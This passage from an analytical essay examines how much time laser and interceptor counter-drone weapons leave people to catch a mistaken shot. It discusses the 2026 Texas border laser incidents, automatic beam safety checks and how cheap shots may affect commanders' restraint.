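Some of the advantages Cannin lists also conflict with each other. He values weapons that are silent, invisible and hard to attribute, but people can't respond to a warning they don't notice. The sequence works better if it begins with an obvious signal, such as the long-range audio device he mentions. Even a mild step can do serious harm if the crew has misidentified the target. A beam that temporarily blinds a drone's camera could endanger an airliner if it hit the pilots' eyes.

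Cannin writes mainly about irregular warfare, where armed groups hide among civilians, and less about missiles flying at a ship. He proposes a method without testing it and calls for research to measure the benefits. His argument is most convincing for a slow, unidentified drone that a crew detects early, because the crew then has time to try a mild response and see what happens.

### Stopping a shot halfway

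A person can also cut off a laser beam during the dwell, which leaves a brief chance to veto the shot after the order to fire. The table assumes that a person needs 2 s to notice a mistake and react, and that the crew can destroy or divert the interceptor in flight. It uses the earlier 100 kW laser and 700 m/s interceptor.

| Shot | Time from start of beam or flight to kill | Time left to discover a mistake |
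|---|---|---|
| Laser at 2 km | 0.4 s | None |
| Laser at 5 km | 3.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Laser at 10 km | 24 s | 22 s |
| Interceptor, last shot at 2 km | 2.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Interceptor fired as soon as the track is ready | 22 s | 20 s |

A more powerful laser or a faster interceptor may let the commander give the order later, but it also leaves less time to reverse that order.

When the dwell is long, the laser has an advantage because a person can stop the shot partway and waste only a little electricity, whereas aborting an interceptor wastes the missile and may scatter debris. The interrupted shot may still damage the target, however. If a person cuts the 3.4 s shot after 2 s, the target has already received 59% of the energy needed to make its skin fail, and a camera or another delicate part might fail before the skin does.

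The person also needs a reason to stop the shot within those few seconds. A clearer view through the telescope or a call from the drone's owner could provide one. Without new information, the person is likely to let the shot continue for the same reason they approved it.

### Two mistakes near the Texas border

In two incidents in February 2026, people used a laser on the wrong target. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staff near El Paso fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon. Soldiers had trained them but did not fire it themselves, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The CBP staff thought they were targeting foreign drones but hit at least one party balloon, sources told CBS News (*Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*). Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the shot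 hit no target, but several other outlets also reported balloons.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages American air traffic, announced it would halt flights at El Paso for ten days. It lifted the order after about eight hours, The Jerusalem Post reported.

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock shot down a CBP drone. The agency had launched it without telling the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*. The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. Members of Congress said the weapon was a laser.

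No public account gives the time either crew had to decide. But a balloon drifting at 5 m/s takes 200 s to travel a kilometre, so the first crew could probably have watched for another minute and checked whether the object was moving with the wind. An operator aims this type of laser with a camera, so the crew probably made the mistake despite having an image from that camera.

The soldiers at Fort Hancock needed to know who owned the drone. Even a sharp image might not have shown this, because border agents and smugglers can fly similar models. CBP could have given the soldiers that information before take-off. Extra seconds would have helped only if the soldiers had used them to ask CBP and someone there could have answered quickly.

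The agencies also had months to coordinate. In a letter, US senator Duckworth (2026) describes an FAA complaint that the Pentagon had not supplied the data needed for a safety assessment before El Paso. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that the agencies had coordinated for 14 months and that the law did not require FAA approval. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, said in a closed briefing that the operation "was not well coordinated". Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate, but they do not appear to have published any findings.

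In April the FAA and the Pentagon signed an agreement on using lasers along the border. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), it allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which reduces the need for emergency airspace closures. Crews should therefore spend less time getting permission, but they still have to identify the object. The agreement also doesn't appear to settle who has the final say when the agencies' responsibilities overlap, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026).

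### Keeping the beam off aircraft

The FAA was worried about where the beam might go. An upward-pointing beam that misses its target keeps going and could damage aircraft or satellites. The Congressional Research Service warns that a laser can blind people at much greater distances than it can damage targets, and that light scattered off a target or fog can also hurt exposed eyes. Interceptors are dangerous too, for example because of falling debris, but a laser crew has to check everything behind the target along the line of fire.

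Software can do much of this checking. The laser in the Texas incidents is a 20 kW version of AeroVironment's LOCUST. Each time the operator presses the fire button, the system automatically checks that the beam points away from protected zones, the laser has locked onto its target and the safety switches are set correctly. If any check fails, the laser cannot fire, according to a company post that C4ISRNET quotes.

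In March government teams tested the laser at White Sands. They flew aircraft behind simulated targets, and the aircraft's signals triggered the automatic shut-off, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). At one point the laser briefly puzzled the testers by shutting down because it had detected a signal from an unrelated aeroplane approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away.

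The testers also fired at a grounded Boeing 767 fuselage from the laser's maximum effective range for up to 8 s and found no structural damage. The FAA (2026) concluded that with proper controls such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The fuselage test is good evidence about the effect of a 20 kW beam on an airliner's structure at that distance, but it provides little evidence about more powerful lasers or a pilot's eyes, so safety in those cases depends more on the shut-off.

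Automatic checks take almost none of the operator's time when nothing else is near the line of fire, but they can delay a shot when an aircraft is passing. Suppose an airliner flies at 230 m/s across the line of fire, 10 km away, and the software blocks the laser whenever the beam points within 5 degrees of it. The laser can't fire for about 7.6 s. In that time a 50 m/s drone comes 380 m closer, which the crew can probably accept. The cruise missile comes 1.9 km closer, so the commander could no longer try the laser first and keep an interceptor in reserve.

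A crew that doesn't know why the laser has stopped also loses time finding out. A screen that shows the airliner and when the delay is expected to end would let the commander choose an interceptor sooner.

### Cheap shots and restraint

An interceptor's price and scarcity give a commander a reason to pause before firing. A laser shot that costs a few dollars largely removes that reason. A simple calculation shows when this should matter. Firing is worthwhile if the probability that the target is hostile exceeds:

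(cost of the shot + cost of a mistaken shot) / (damage prevented + cost of a mistaken shot)

Suppose a hostile drone would cause $200,000 of damage, a friendly one is worth $100,000, every shot works, and the only alternative to firing is to do nothing. With a $50,000 interceptor, the commander should fire if the drone is at least 50% likely to be hostile. With a $3 laser shot, the threshold falls to 33%. With a $400,000 missile, firing is never worth the cost.

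The price of a shot matters much less when the possible losses are large. If the target may be about to destroy a $2 billion ship, and a mistaken shot would cost $1 billion, the threshold for firing is 33.4% with a $2 million missile and 33.3% with the laser. Money can't properly measure the loss of an airliner full of people, but placing a higher value on their lives would make the weapon's price matter even less. Cheaper shots will therefore probably weaken restraint mainly against small drones, balloons and other targets whose loss seems unimportant.

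Commanders in the Red Sea still fired expensive missiles at cheap drones. General Erik Kurilla, then head of Central Command, told lawmakers in 2024 that he would like more directed-energy weapons to save missiles. But he said that letting a drone hit a $2 billion ship with 300 sailors would be worse than using the missile, according to a report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Commanders may be more willing to use scarce missiles when sailors' lives are at risk than when a drone is only conducting surveillance from a distance.

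Low cost per shot can also make waiting easier, because a commander with plenty of shots has less reason to fire early for fear of facing several threats at once with few missiles left. But Israeli defence sources expect crews to use the laser's speed to fire sooner. They told The Jerusalem Post that lasers could often stop threats almost immediately after launch, while the threats are still over enemy territory, and would give crews more chances to hit after a miss. Intercepting them that early would spare many civilians a run to a shelter but leave the crew less time to decide on the first shot.

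Soldiers on the Texas border have since begun to destroy some drones with the laser. They shot down three on 25 and 26 August and eleven in total over ten days, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. The military already had jammers that could send drones back, but Colonel Robert Felicio, a commander there, said that those drones could return, whereas the laser removed them for good. The episode shows that having a laser can lead a crew to use more force than before, contrary to Cannin's hopes. It doesn't show that the low price, about $3 a shot according to AeroVironment, made soldiers readier to fire, because the advantage Felicio gave was permanence.

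These decisions may not have been rushed. According to Lopez (2026), in *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, the Army judged one of the first three drones hostile because it was directly supporting activities that physically threatened American personnel. Felicio said soldiers sometimes see the same drones repeatedly. In such cases a crew can study a drone over several visits, ask other agencies about it and still decide to jam it instead of burning it.
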